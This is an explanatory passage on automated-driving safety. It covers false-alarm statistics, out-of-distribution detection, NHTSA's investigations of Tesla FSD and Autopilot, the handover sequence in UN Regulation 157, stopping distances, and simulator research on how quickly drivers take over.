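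Delays matter because the car repeats its checks so often. Suppose a check runs once a second and wrongly reports a problem only once in 10,000 times. A half-hour drive includes 1,800 checks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.9999^1,800 ≈ 16%,

or about one drive in six. Requiring three bad readings in a row would almost eliminate these alarms. It would do little about a smear on the lens, though, because that affects every reading until somebody wipes it off.

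If a system waits five seconds to confirm a problem, a car moving at 40 mph travels about 90 metres in that time, and if the problem is real, it does so outside the system's limits. A long delay is reasonable when rain is slowly getting heavier, provided the car can still drive safely in the meantime, but it would be reckless when a camera has gone blank.

### Learned driving models

All of these checks work through a list. What a *learned driving model*, a neural network that engineers train on recorded driving, can handle also depends on its recordings, and no list of measurements in millimetres or lux can capture that limit. For example, if a lorry carrying working traffic lights appeared on an approved motorway in clear daylight, every listed attribute would be within bounds, but the scene could be unlike anything in the training data. Engineers call such an input *out of distribution*.

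The network produces a path for the car to follow whatever image it receives, so something else has to determine whether that path can be trusted.

The option that takes the least computing power is to use the network's confidence score. But training adjusts that score only on the training images, and the network can give a high score to an image that resembles none of them. Another option is to train several networks separately and treat disagreement among them as a warning. This takes more computing power, and networks with the same gap in their training data can all make the same mistake.

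Engineers can also train a separate model to estimate how probable an image is, given the training images, and have the car refuse to operate when the estimate is low. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed that this method can fail badly. They trained such models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models rated the house numbers as more probable than photographs of the kind they had trained on. A car relying on these estimates could treat an unfamiliar scene as especially familiar.

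Researchers have since developed better methods, but each still needs a threshold. Engineers set that threshold using unusual scenes they thought to collect or simulate, so a good result on those scenes is weak evidence of how the method will perform on scenes nobody thought of.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), the Level 2 feature described earlier, has a discouraging public record in fog and glare, even though these should be easier cases because every designer knows about them. FSD relies on cameras and learned software. When Tesla began to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021, it added a *degradation detection system* meant to detect poor visibility and warn the driver.

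The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024. The agency had reports of four crashes, including one in which a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. In other crashes, identified through Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

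DRIVE PILOT can mistake an empty desert road for a blocked sensor and decline to operate. A camera system may make the opposite error. If it fails to detect the car ahead through glare, its output may be the same as on an empty road, so it keeps driving. A second kind of sensor can help in both cases, because fog or glare that stops a camera from detecting a car may have little effect on radar.

Tesla began work on an improved detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. However, NHTSA notes that Tesla told investors in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" technique eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras.

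A detection rate can't be calculated from the nine crashes, because nobody has published the number of drives on which the system detected fog in time and the driver took over safely. The count of failures may also be too low, because Tesla said limits in its data prevented it from identifying all the relevant crashes.

The inquiry was still open in October 2026. In March, NHTSA had upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars, which could become the basis for a recall, according to Transport Topics. In July, NHTSA sent Tesla a 24-part request, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In one part, NHTSA asks for an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline for some of them in its *Memo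 Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

### False refusals and false permissions

Any imperfect check will make both kinds of error, and a maker can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other. Take an invented example in which a car meets 1,000 situations, 50 of them unsafe for the system. Its check catches 95% of the unsafe situations and wrongly refuses 10% of the safe ones. On average, the results are:

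| | System refuses | System drives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe situations | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Safe situations | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 142.5 | 857.5 | 1,000 |

The system refuses about 142 times, and two thirds of those refusals are unnecessary, even though the check is right at least 90% of the time in both safe and unsafe situations. Safe situations are so much more common that wrongly refusing a tenth of them produces more refusals than correctly refusing nearly all the unsafe ones. If only 5 situations in 1,000 were unsafe, the same check would refuse about 104 times, and 95% of its refusals would be unnecessary.

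The check is still useful. Of the situations in which the system drives, it reduces the share that are unsafe from 5% to about 0.3%.

If the maker then tightens the threshold so that the check catches 99% of the unsafe situations but wrongly refuses 25% of the safe ones, false permissions fall from 2.5 to 0.5 and false refusals rise from 95 to 237.5. That is about 71 extra false refusals for each false permission avoided, so the stricter setting is worthwhile only if a false permission is more than about 71 times as bad as a false refusal.

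That condition may well hold before the feature starts, when a false refusal only inconveniences an alert driver. It is harder to meet in a moving Level 3 car, where each false refusal also brings the risk of a handover.

The feature is often unavailable on roads that look fine to the driver, and she is usually right to think it could have handled them. She rarely learns when the system has wrongly allowed the feature to operate, because most of those drives end without a crash and feel like any other. Her experience therefore tends to make the check seem too cautious, whether or not it is.

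She might stop using the feature, which human-factors researchers call *disuse*. She then loses any benefit it offered, and the maker loses a customer for it. More dangerously, she might treat a takeover request as probably another false alarm and finish her sentence before looking up. Drivers of Level 2 cars may also try to get around a refusal, such as by switching the feature on again as soon as the car allows it.

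Giving an accurate reason should help. A driver who reads that the windscreen has fogged up can confirm it and turn on the heater. DRIVE PILOT has such a message. But drivers learn to doubt later messages if they stop in the desert to clean a sensor and find it spotless.

### Whether Level 2 systems should also have to refuse

A Level 3 system must enforce its ODD to be approved under UN Regulation 157. Under J3016, the driver is responsible for this at Level 2, but Khastgir argued in a note to PAS 1883 that drivers should not be able to activate a Level 1 or Level 2 feature when its ODD conditions are not met.

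In the United States, the argument grew out of two fatal crashes in Florida involving Tesla's Autopilot, in Williston in 2016 and Delray Beach in 2019. In both, a lorry crossed the path of a Tesla on a divided highway, and neither Autopilot nor the driver braked for it. According to Tesla's manual, the steering feature was meant for limited-access highways, which have no cross traffic, but drivers could also use it on these roads.

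The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents but can't issue rules, blamed the crashes partly on this freedom. After Williston, it recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers add safeguards to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked NHTSA to develop a method for verifying that carmakers had done so. The NTSB later found that Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot and NHTSA's failure to develop that method contributed to the Delray Beach crash.

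Tesla told the investigators that such limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. This position closely follows the division of roles in J3016. It also has some practical merit, since an alert driver can spot a flooded lane or a new junction missing from the map.

As a safety argument, though, it depends on a driver who knows the limits and is paying attention, and a driver can easily do neither. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes a Tesla that drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that the feature was on, but if his account is accurate, no one was judging whether conditions were within the system's limits.

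The limit at issue in Florida was also one of the easiest to check. A navigation map shows whether a road has junctions, and the car can consult it before the feature starts, when a refusal creates no handover. Restricting Autopilot to roads without junctions would have kept it off at both crash sites. The two drivers would then have had to steer, but it is less clear whether they would have survived, because inattentive people also crash without any assistance.

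NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. CBT News' *U.S. safety regulators scrutinize changes to Tesla's autonomous vehicles* reports that since 2016 the agency had investigated more than 30 collisions, with at least 14 deaths. The investigation led to a recall in December 2023 of about 2.03 million cars, nearly every Tesla on American roads, which Tesla carried out with a software update.

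The remedy did less than the NTSB had asked for, since an attentive driver could still switch on the steering feature outside the roads it was intended for. The remedy made the warnings more prominent and added checks on the driver's attention, including extra ones when the feature was used off limited-access highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings would lose the feature for a time. In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened another into whether the remedy was adequate, citing further crashes in updated cars.

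Unlike refusal, extra monitoring keeps the assistance available to drivers who use it well. But it depends entirely on the car's ability to detect inattention, a problem discussed in the later section on supervision.

Level 2 features have spread to more kinds of road. Tesla designed FSD for city streets as well as motorways, so a restriction by road type would exclude very little of its use. The remaining limits mostly concern weather and visibility, where the car's checks are weakest. A law requiring FSD to refuse to operate in fog or glare would not have helped in crashes where the car never detected that its cameras were impaired. But it would have given Tesla a stronger reason to improve the detection, and given regulators a clear standard for testing it.

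In September 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft mandatory standard that Level 2 systems would have to meet before cars go on sale. It planned to apply the standard from 2027. The draft includes track and road tests and detailed requirements for monitoring the driver's hands and eyes. Many other countries apply UN Regulation 171, covered later, to the same class of systems. In the United States, a maker can sell a Level 2 feature without prior approval, and NHTSA generally steps in only once it has evidence of a defect, which in Autopilot's case took years of crashes.

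A rule on refusal could reasonably treat limits differently depending on how well a car can check them. Road type is a good candidate for a strict rule at Level 2, because a map check is simple, mostly accurate and possible before the feature starts. For rain, glare and fog, a blanket duty to withdraw could produce many false refusals in a moving car and still miss the worst cases. It would make more sense for these conditions to require a maker to show, in closed-track tests, how early its system detects a failing camera and how much time that leaves the driver.

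## The request to take over and the seconds that follow

When a Level 3 system reaches its limits, it must hand control to a driver who may be busy with something else, such as email. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for this handover in cars with automated lane keeping, which stay in their lane and control their speed while the driver looks away. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States or China.

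The first version took effect in January 2021 and limited the systems to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow lane changes and speeds up to 130 km/h. *UN R157* (2022), a page on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, summarises four later supplements, none of which seems to change the countdown or the braking described here.

### From the button to the standstill

The regulation describes the handover in scattered clauses, but they add up to seven states:

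1. The system is off, as it is at the start of every trip. The driver has to switch it on deliberately. It may start only if she is belted in her seat and available to take over, the self-check has found no fault, the data recorder works, and the weather and the road are suitable. The road must also bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. If the system refuses, the car has to display that it is unavailable.
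2. The system is driving. The driver can look away, but if any of the starting conditions lapses, the system normally has to issue a takeover request at once.
3. The system can no longer confirm that the driver is available. It needs at least two signs from the past 30 seconds, such as blinking or a conscious movement of the head. Without them it has to warn her immediately, and after 15 seconds of warning at the latest it has to issue a takeover request. It skips this state if she unbuckles her belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.
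4. The takeover request begins, with a visual signal and either a sound or something she can feel. The display shows a picture of hands and a steering wheel. The system keeps driving and may slow down, but it should not stop unless the traffic or another hazard requires it.
5. The request escalates, no later than four seconds after it began. If the car is moving, the warning must now include something she can feel, such as a vibration.
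6. The car starts a stopping manoeuvre, which the regulation calls a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no earlier than ten seconds after the request began. The hazard lights come on, and the system aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s², about half of what a car can manage in an emergency on a dry road.
7. The car is at a standstill. The system switches itself off, the hazard lights stay on, and the car does not move again until somebody drives it. The driver cannot use the system again until she has restarted the car.

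The driver can end the sequence at any point in states 4 to 6 by taking over. After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, the car may go straight to the stopping manoeuvre.

The ten seconds are a minimum and the 4 m/s² is a target maximum, so a manufacturer can give the driver more time and brake more gently. DRIVE PILOT's ten-second limit suggests that a manufacturer may give the driver no more than the UN minimum.

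State 3 can add a good deal of time. Suppose the driver dozes off just after the system has confirmed that she is available. The system may take 30 seconds to detect that she is asleep, warn her for another 15, and then wait at least 10 more before it brakes. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 2 km in those 55 seconds. The danger is reduced because the system can still drive and the road is still within its limits. But if fog appears during the first 45 seconds, the takeover request goes to a sleeping driver.

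### What starts the countdown

The regulation distinguishes planned events from unplanned ones. A planned event is known in advance, such as reaching the motorway exit the driver has to take. The system has to issue the request early enough that the car would stop before the exit if the driver ignored it.

The system must issue the request to take over as soon as it detects an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, an approaching ambulance, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry. It must do the same when it detects any failure that prevents it from meeting the regulation's requirements.

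The driver can also trigger a takeover request by pressing a pedal or switching on the indicator, if the input is strong enough to seem intentional. This covers drivers who have begun to drive without fully taking over.

### What counts as taking over

During a request, the system may switch off when it detects that the driver has taken hold of the wheel and is attentive. To assess her attention, it checks whether she is looking at the road or the mirrors, or where her head is pointing. She can also take over by steering, or by using a pedal while she holds the wheel. If she brakes without holding the wheel, the car slows but the system stays on, because otherwise nobody would be steering.

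She can also end the request by pressing the button that started the system. The car has to guard against an accidental press and ensure that she has control of the steering, for example by having the button on the wheel. The regulation does not require the car to check where she is looking when she uses the button, so she could end the request and take over the driving while still reading her email.

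Even the stricter check covers only the driver's hands and the direction of her gaze, so it can confirm that she is looking at the road but not that she has noticed a motorcycle on her left.

Several rules are meant to make the change easier. The system has to run the wipers, demister and lights as needed so that the driver does not take over behind a fogged windscreen. Films and messages on the car's own screens must disappear when the request begins, although the rule does not cover her phone. When the system switches off, the UN rule forbids it to pass automatically to another feature that steers or controls speed continuously, as the American version of DRIVE PILOT can. The rule does allow some corrective steering that fades as she gets used to driving again.

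The UN rule lets the system keep control against the driver's wishes in two cases. The system may delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger of a collision has passed, and it may weaken or suppress a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision. SAE International expects a Level 3 car to give up the driving when the user asks, so the rule makes an exception for the last moments before a crash. The exception seems sensible, since a startled driver may first pull the wheel in the wrong direction.

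### Time budget, takeover time and takeover buffer

Whether a handover leaves enough time depends on the time budget, which ends when the person must be in control, and on her *takeover time*, which runs from the request to deliberate control of the car. The *takeover buffer* is the difference:

takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time.

With a time budget of ten seconds, a driver who needs six seconds to take over has a four-second buffer, which she can use to check her mirrors before she has to do anything difficult. A driver who needs twelve seconds runs out of time two seconds before she is ready.

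The consequences of a negative buffer depend on what ends the budget. If it ends only because the car starts its stopping manoeuvre, the slower driver takes over after the car has been braking for two seconds. A car travelling at 130 km/h would have slowed to about 100 km/h by then, which is awkward in a fast lane but does not in itself cause a crash. If the budget ends at a closed lane and the car cannot stop before it, she takes over too late to avoid the closure.

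Takeover times vary from person to person, so the average is a poor guide to whether the time budget is long enough. If the average is six seconds but 5% of drivers need eleven, a ten-second budget is too short for those drivers.

### The countdown in metres

A car travels 16.7 metres a second at 60 km/h and 36.1 at 130 km/h. Its stopping distance under steady braking is v² ÷ 2a, where v is the speed in metres a second and a is the deceleration. The table applies this formula to a request that the driver does not answer, with the shortest permitted countdown and braking at 4 m/s².

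| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Braking distance at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total distance | 201 m | 524 m |
| Total time | 14 s | 19 s |
| Minimum forward sensor range in the regulation | 46 m | 150 m |

Braking distance depends on the square of the speed, so it rises nearly fivefold when the speed slightly more than doubles. Gentler braking lengthens it further. At 2 m/s² from 130 km/h, the car would need 326 metres to stop after the countdown.

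For a planned event, the totals are easy to provide. The exit is on the map, so the system can issue its request 524 metres or two kilometres before the exit, without any sensor having detected it.

A car cannot ask the driver to take over because of an obstacle until it detects the obstacle. At 130 km/h, it would have to do so from 524 metres away to give the driver ten seconds to respond and still stop gently if she does not. The range that sensors are required to have is less than a third of that. A car with a range of 150 metres could give the full ten seconds and still stop gently only at speeds up to about 46 km/h.

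### Why an obstacle has to be the system's problem

Suppose a car at 130 km/h detects a stationary lorry at 150 metres. It would reach the lorry in 4.2 seconds, but the driver's time budget is shorter because she has to take control while she can still avoid the crash. Braking hard at 8 m/s², she needs about 82 metres to stop, which leaves 68 metres, or 1.9 seconds, to look up, understand what she sees and get her foot on the brake. At 60 km/h, with the lorry detected at 46 metres, she would have 1.7 seconds.

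A driver who was watching the road might just manage to take over in time. A driver who was reading almost certainly would not, and she would learn from a warning tone only that something was wrong.

The regulation therefore makes the system responsible for stopping behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates. The minimum sensor ranges are set to allow this, assuming braking at 5 m/s². A car braking at that rate needs 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 130 metres from 130 km/h. The minimum ranges leave a further 18 to 20 metres for the system to recognise the obstacle and start braking, which is about half a second at the higher speed.

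A car needs more distance to stop on a slippery road, and its sensors have a shorter range in fog. In either case, the system has to slow the car until it can stop within the distance its sensors cover.

If a collision is imminent and braking at 5 m/s² would no longer prevent it, the system has to carry out an emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary, and may also swerve. This applies during a takeover request too, because the system has to keep driving until the driver has taken over. If a load falls from a lorry, for example, the system has to avoid it and ask the driver to take over the driving afterwards.

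The rule for a vehicle that cuts in shows how little time the regulation expects the system to need. If the other car holds a steady, slower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres a second. If the other car is 40 km/h slower, the threshold comes to 1.3 seconds. No takeover request could be of any use in that time.

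At speeds up to 60 km/h, the regulation requires the system to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who walks across the car's path. Above that speed, it requires only strategies that reduce the potential for a collision. The regulation allows that a system may not avoid every crash in situations the regulation does not specify, but it forbids the system to switch itself off in those situations. A manufacturer cannot meet its obligations by handing over the car a second before impact. National law determines who is responsible for a crash during the countdown. The car's data recorder must store the time and cause of each takeover request.

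### A stop that Level 3 does not guarantee

A Level 3 car may brake to a stop if the fallback-ready user fails to respond. The UN regulation requires this, but SAE International's definition does not. Two Level 3 cars can therefore respond very differently to a sleeping user, so a buyer would need to know which rules the maker followed.

China has adopted a similar requirement. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the country's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, published in July 2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. If the fallback user of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and aim to stop at the roadside. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes it unsafe to reach the roadside.

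A car with the required stopping manoeuvre is still Level 3 rather than Level 4, because the driver must be ready to take over if something important breaks. Under the UN regulation, the system may no longer meet its requirements after a severe failure, but it is expected to try to hand control safely to the driver.

### Stopping in a live lane

The UN rule requires the car to stop where the risk is lowest under the circumstances, which may be the hard shoulder or the lane the car is already in. A system limited to 60 km/h does not need to be able to change lanes, but a faster one must be able to do so during the stopping manoeuvre. It changes lanes only when that lowers the risk.

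A rough calculation shows why speed matters here. In this example, the car has stopped in its lane and a van is approaching, with a second car two seconds behind it. The van swerves at the last moment. The second driver sees the stationary car for the first time, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 8 m/s². She hits it at about 43 km/h if she was travelling at 60 km/h, and at about 115 km/h if she was travelling at 130 km/h.

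Braking is probably safer than standing still afterward, because the drivers immediately behind can see the brake lights and hazard lights and slow down too. The danger grows once the car has stopped and drivers who did not see it stop approach from behind. If the person inside is ill or asleep, the car may stay there for some time.

Reaching the shoulder can be difficult. The system normally has to wait three seconds after the manoeuvre begins before starting a lane change, and it has to aim not to make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3.7 m/s². Meanwhile the car is slowing down, which widens the difference in speed between it and the moving traffic and makes a suitable gap harder to find. The shoulder may also be closed or missing.

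The reason for the request also affects where the car can stop safely. If the driver is asleep but the sensors work and the road is clear, the system should be able to find a shoulder. The regulation sets no time limit on the manoeuvre, so the car could in principle drive on slowly to a better place. If the camera has failed, the car has to stop using its remaining sensors, and changing lanes could be more dangerous than stopping where it is.

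A stop in a live lane is therefore a poor outcome that the regulation accepts because a car that keeps going with neither a working system nor a driver is worse. This is a reason to have the stop, but also a reason not to give a short countdown to a driver who needs only a few more seconds. A maker can reduce the number of such stops by having the system warn the driver earlier or keep driving for longer while it is safe.

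### What the UN's general regulation changes

Regulation 157 covers lane keeping on motorways with a driver in the seat. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved rules for automated driving systems in general, including those with no driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. The version for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals is draft UN Regulation 185, which is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to governments on 30 July. It counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so the earliest it can be adopted is the end of January 2027.

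The other version is a global technical regulation, which each country has to take into its own law. The United States belongs to the treaty that covers these regulations. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country may adopt all or part of one, or give written notice that it cannot. The UN's approval of a guaranteed countdown therefore does not by itself give American drivers one.

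The new rules sort features by whether they need a fallback user, who resumes control on request. "ADSF-1" features need one and "ADSF-2" features do not, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an account by the automotive security company AUTOCRYPT. The division falls roughly between SAE's Levels 3 and 4.

AUTOCRYPT also describes a duty to verify that the fallback user is ready before the system transfers control. If this duty applies to every way of taking over, it would close the gap in Regulation 157 that lets a driver take over by pressing the button without looking up. If there is no fallback user, or the user does not respond, the car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", which is in effect the same safe stop.

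GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* records that the forum's experts were still amending the fallback requirements shortly before the vote. It also describes a broader change of method, in which the rules rely more on the maker's safety management, its documented case that the system is safe and its monitoring of cars in use than on tests with a fixed pass mark. This probably gives makers more freedom to set the timing of a handover, provided they can justify it. They could allow a longer countdown where drivers need one, but a regulator would find it harder to reject a weak justification than a nine-second countdown that fell short of a fixed minimum.

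The global version may keep some fixed numbers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a proposed amendment to it that would set a deceleration of 4 m/s² in a table on the fallback, the same figure as in Regulation 157.

SAE International has proposed that both kinds of feature should have to aim for a stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules once the car has left its ODD. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises the proposal, which is for the guidance that will accompany the rules. A system would have to plan to stop even when a fallback user is present, which goes further than SAE's own definition of Level 3.

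Regulation 157 will remain in force when the general regulation arrives. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they already have approval under the general regulation. If the plan is adopted, the maker of a motorway system could choose between Regulation 157, which has a ten-second minimum, and the general regulation, under which it has to justify more of the handover itself.

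## How well drivers take over when asked

Under the UN rule, a driver has at least ten seconds after a takeover request before the stopping manoeuvre begins. Since about 2010, researchers have run many experiments on how drivers respond within similar time limits, mostly in driving simulators. The average driver usually starts steering or braking within two to five seconds. A few take several times as long, and many who respond quickly have not yet understood the traffic around them.

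### The steps inside a takeover

Suppose the commuter is typing a message when the chime sounds. She has to notice it, look up, put the phone down, and move her hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. She also has to understand what is happening on the road, decide what to do and do it. These steps overlap, so her hands may reach the wheel while she is still working out why she needs to take over.

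Psychologists call a driver's understanding of the traffic around her *situational awareness* and divide it into three levels. At the lowest level, she perceives what is around her, such as a row of brake lights. At the second, she comprehends what it means, perhaps that the left lane is closing. At the highest, she anticipates what will happen next, such as a van moving into her lane.

Most of the time drivers need to take over comes after they have looked up at the road. In *Getting back in the loop*, Portron, Perrotte and colleagues (2024) tracked the eyes of students who were watching a film in a simulator when a takeover request came. On their first drive, the students looked at the road after about one second on average, but needed another two to three seconds to switch the automation off.

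Researchers disagree about when to stop timing a takeover. Some stop when the driver's hands touch the wheel. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, stop at the first deliberate input, usually a turn of the wheel by more than two degrees or a press of the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. They point out that the time people need to reach the controls hardly varies between situations, probably because grabbing the wheel is largely a reflex. A driver who grabs it within a second may still not know why she needs to take over.

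Even the first deliberate input marks only the start of driving. In a road study by Pipkorn and colleagues (2024), drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they were watching the road ahead as much as in normal driving, according to Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*

### What a deadline does to takeover time

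Many experiments give drivers seven seconds to take over. In 2013, Gold and colleagues compared this with five seconds for drivers travelling at 120 km/h. The drivers took over after an average of 2.10 seconds when given five seconds and 2.89 seconds when given seven. Time pressure of this sort makes drivers overreact. Gold and colleagues found that situational awareness was low even with seven seconds.

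Other researchers have tested a wider range of time budgets, up to ten seconds in Shahini and colleagues (2023) and up to fifteen in Wu and colleagues (2024). The figures in the table come from a review by Liang and colleagues.

| Experiment | Speed | Time budgets | Average takeover times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues | 120 km/h | 5, 7 s | 2.10, 2.89 s |
| Shahini and colleagues | 64 km/h | 5, 8, 10 s | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 s |
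| Wu and colleagues | 60 km/h | 3, 7, 11, 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 s |

When Wu and colleagues raised the time budget from three seconds to fifteen, the average takeover time rose by only about one second. The takeover buffer, which is the time left once the driver has taken over, grew from about one second to twelve. They recommended a fifteen-second budget.

The table also shows that people respond to urgency. A driver who takes over after two seconds because a crash is three seconds away might have waited longer if she could have. Her takeover time therefore measures how fast she can act under pressure rather than how long she needs to feel ready.

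Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let drivers resume control at their own pace and concluded that seven seconds may be too short for most drivers in real takeovers. This is consistent with the fast averages from emergency experiments, because drivers in those experiments had to hurry.

Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in a meta-analysis and found a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and individual drivers will have varied even more. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device, and when the warning combined a visual signal with sound or vibration.

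### Phones, puzzles and popcorn

The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes what people do with the objects in their hands when asked to take over. Researchers analysed the simulator drives of 87 people, 63 at University College London and 24 at Loughborough University. Each person did eight drives, six with an activity such as reading and two without one.

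The car drove itself for two to four minutes, either at 68 mph towards roadworks or at 37 mph in a traffic jam that then cleared. Participants heard a beep and received a message asking them to take over. They had 30 seconds to take over, and nobody had told them about the ten-second rule. They had been instructed to take control as soon as they felt "ready and safe to do so". Cameras recorded whether they put the activity away.

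The table gives the results from UCL, the larger site.

| Activity | Average takeover time | Share who stopped the activity completely |
|---|---|---|
| Game on a handheld phone | 4.58 s | 12% |
| Word search or sudoku | 4.43 s | 80% |
| Magazine | 4.33 s | over 90% |
| Film on a phone in a cradle | 4.28 s | 16% |
| Pretend popcorn (cotton balls) | 4.02 s | 81% |
| Drinking water | 3.11 s | 88% |
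| Nothing | 3.1 s | – |

Phones caused the most trouble. Many people could not switch the game off, so they left the phone on the passenger seat with the music playing and glanced back at it while they drove. Others tried to pause the film, gave up and took the wheel with the film still running. Some drove with a pen in one hand or kept eating the cotton balls, while others carefully put the cap back on the pen before taking over.

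The handheld game produced the longest average takeover time at both sites. The averages therefore don't support the Department for Transport's conclusion that people took over faster after using a phone because they skipped putting it away. They do show that a driver can take over in an ordinary four or five seconds with a game still running beside her.

At Loughborough, 83% of players stopped the phone game completely, compared with 12% at UCL. People at Loughborough had to say "Ready to drive" and wait for a researcher to hand over control, which may have prompted them to stop the game first. If so, requiring drivers to confirm that they are ready might make takeovers better, though slower.

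After the request, participants looked mostly at the road ahead and the speedometer. During the takeover and the next 30 seconds, they looked at the rear-view mirror for an average of a quarter of a second, and five never looked at a mirror on any drive. About 17% at UCL and 10% at Loughborough failed to adjust to the new traffic speed within 30 seconds.

These figures are harder to interpret because the same people did not also do an ordinary drive for comparison, and plenty of drivers neglect their mirrors anyway. At UCL, for example, drivers strayed from their lane on roughly half the drives, whether they had been gaming or doing nothing. The simulator's steering could explain much of the straying, since some drivers complained that it felt too light or too stiff.

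### Why some activities and roads are harder

In *Non-driving related tasks in the context of Level 3 driving automation*, Shi (2024) used research on *task switching*, the loss of time and accuracy when people drop one task and take up another, to explain the differences between activities. Two experiments in a real car and a meta-analysis supported the idea that people take over sooner when the activity makes mental demands similar to those of driving. Drivers doing such activities also kept further from a collision.

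This ranks the activities but, as Shi acknowledges, does not show that any of them is safe. A regulator could use the ranking to decide which activities to worry about first, but would need a separate standard for how good a takeover has to be.

Traffic can affect takeover time more than what the driver was doing beforehand. Körber and colleagues (2016) compared takeovers with and without a phone conversation at different traffic densities. Among younger drivers with nothing else to do, the average takeover time rose from 2.58 seconds in light traffic to 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. The phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any density. A driver who has to change lanes on a busy road must first find a gap, whether or not she has been on the phone.

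Age has a less consistent effect. Körber and colleagues found no significant difference between younger and older drivers. In Li and colleagues (2018), where participants read beforehand, younger drivers took 3.61 seconds and older ones 4.33. Older people may want more time than they need. Yin and Pan (2020) found that they preferred a time budget of 45 seconds to one of 15.

### How long the car has been driving

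Most experiments let the car drive for only a few minutes before it asks the driver to take over, but Portron and colleagues tested periods of up to an hour. They divided about 50 students into four groups, and a simulated car drove each group for 5, 15, 45 or 60 minutes at 113 km/h while a superhero film played. The car ahead then braked sharply to 33 km/h, and the system asked the student to take over 8.3 seconds before the cars would have collided. Each student did this twice, with a ten-minute break in between.

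| Automated driving | Students | Average takeover time, first drive | Crashed on first drive | Crashed on second drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 13 | 3.2 s | 15% | 15% |
| 15 minutes | 13 | 3.5 s | 0% | 0% |
| 45 minutes | 13 | 4.1 s | 23% | 31% |
| 60 minutes | 12 | 4.5 s | 8% | 15% |

Portron and colleagues asked whether performance would worsen steadily as the drive got longer. Drowsiness rose steadily and takeover times also rose, but crashes did not follow the same pattern. On the first drive, the difference in takeover times was significant only when the researchers pooled the two shorter periods and compared them with the two longer ones.

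These results do not show that 15 minutes is the safe length for an automated drive. The percentages correspond to about 14 crashes, each by a different student. Four of the 13 students in the five-minute group crashed and none in the 15-minute group did, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in ten. The 45-minute group's seven crashes are harder to explain by chance. But if the length of the drive had caused them, the one-hour group should have crashed at least as often, and only about three of its students crashed.

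Other experiments suggest that long periods of automated driving slow drivers' responses. Bourrelly and colleagues (2019) found that drivers reacted more slowly and swerved more sharply after an hour of automated driving than after ten minutes. The effect on crashes remains uncertain.

The 14% crash rate in the experiment by Portron and colleagues would also be an overestimate for a real Level 3 car, because they switched off automatic braking to see how drivers responded without it. A car approved under the UN rule would have had to brake for the vehicle ahead by itself.

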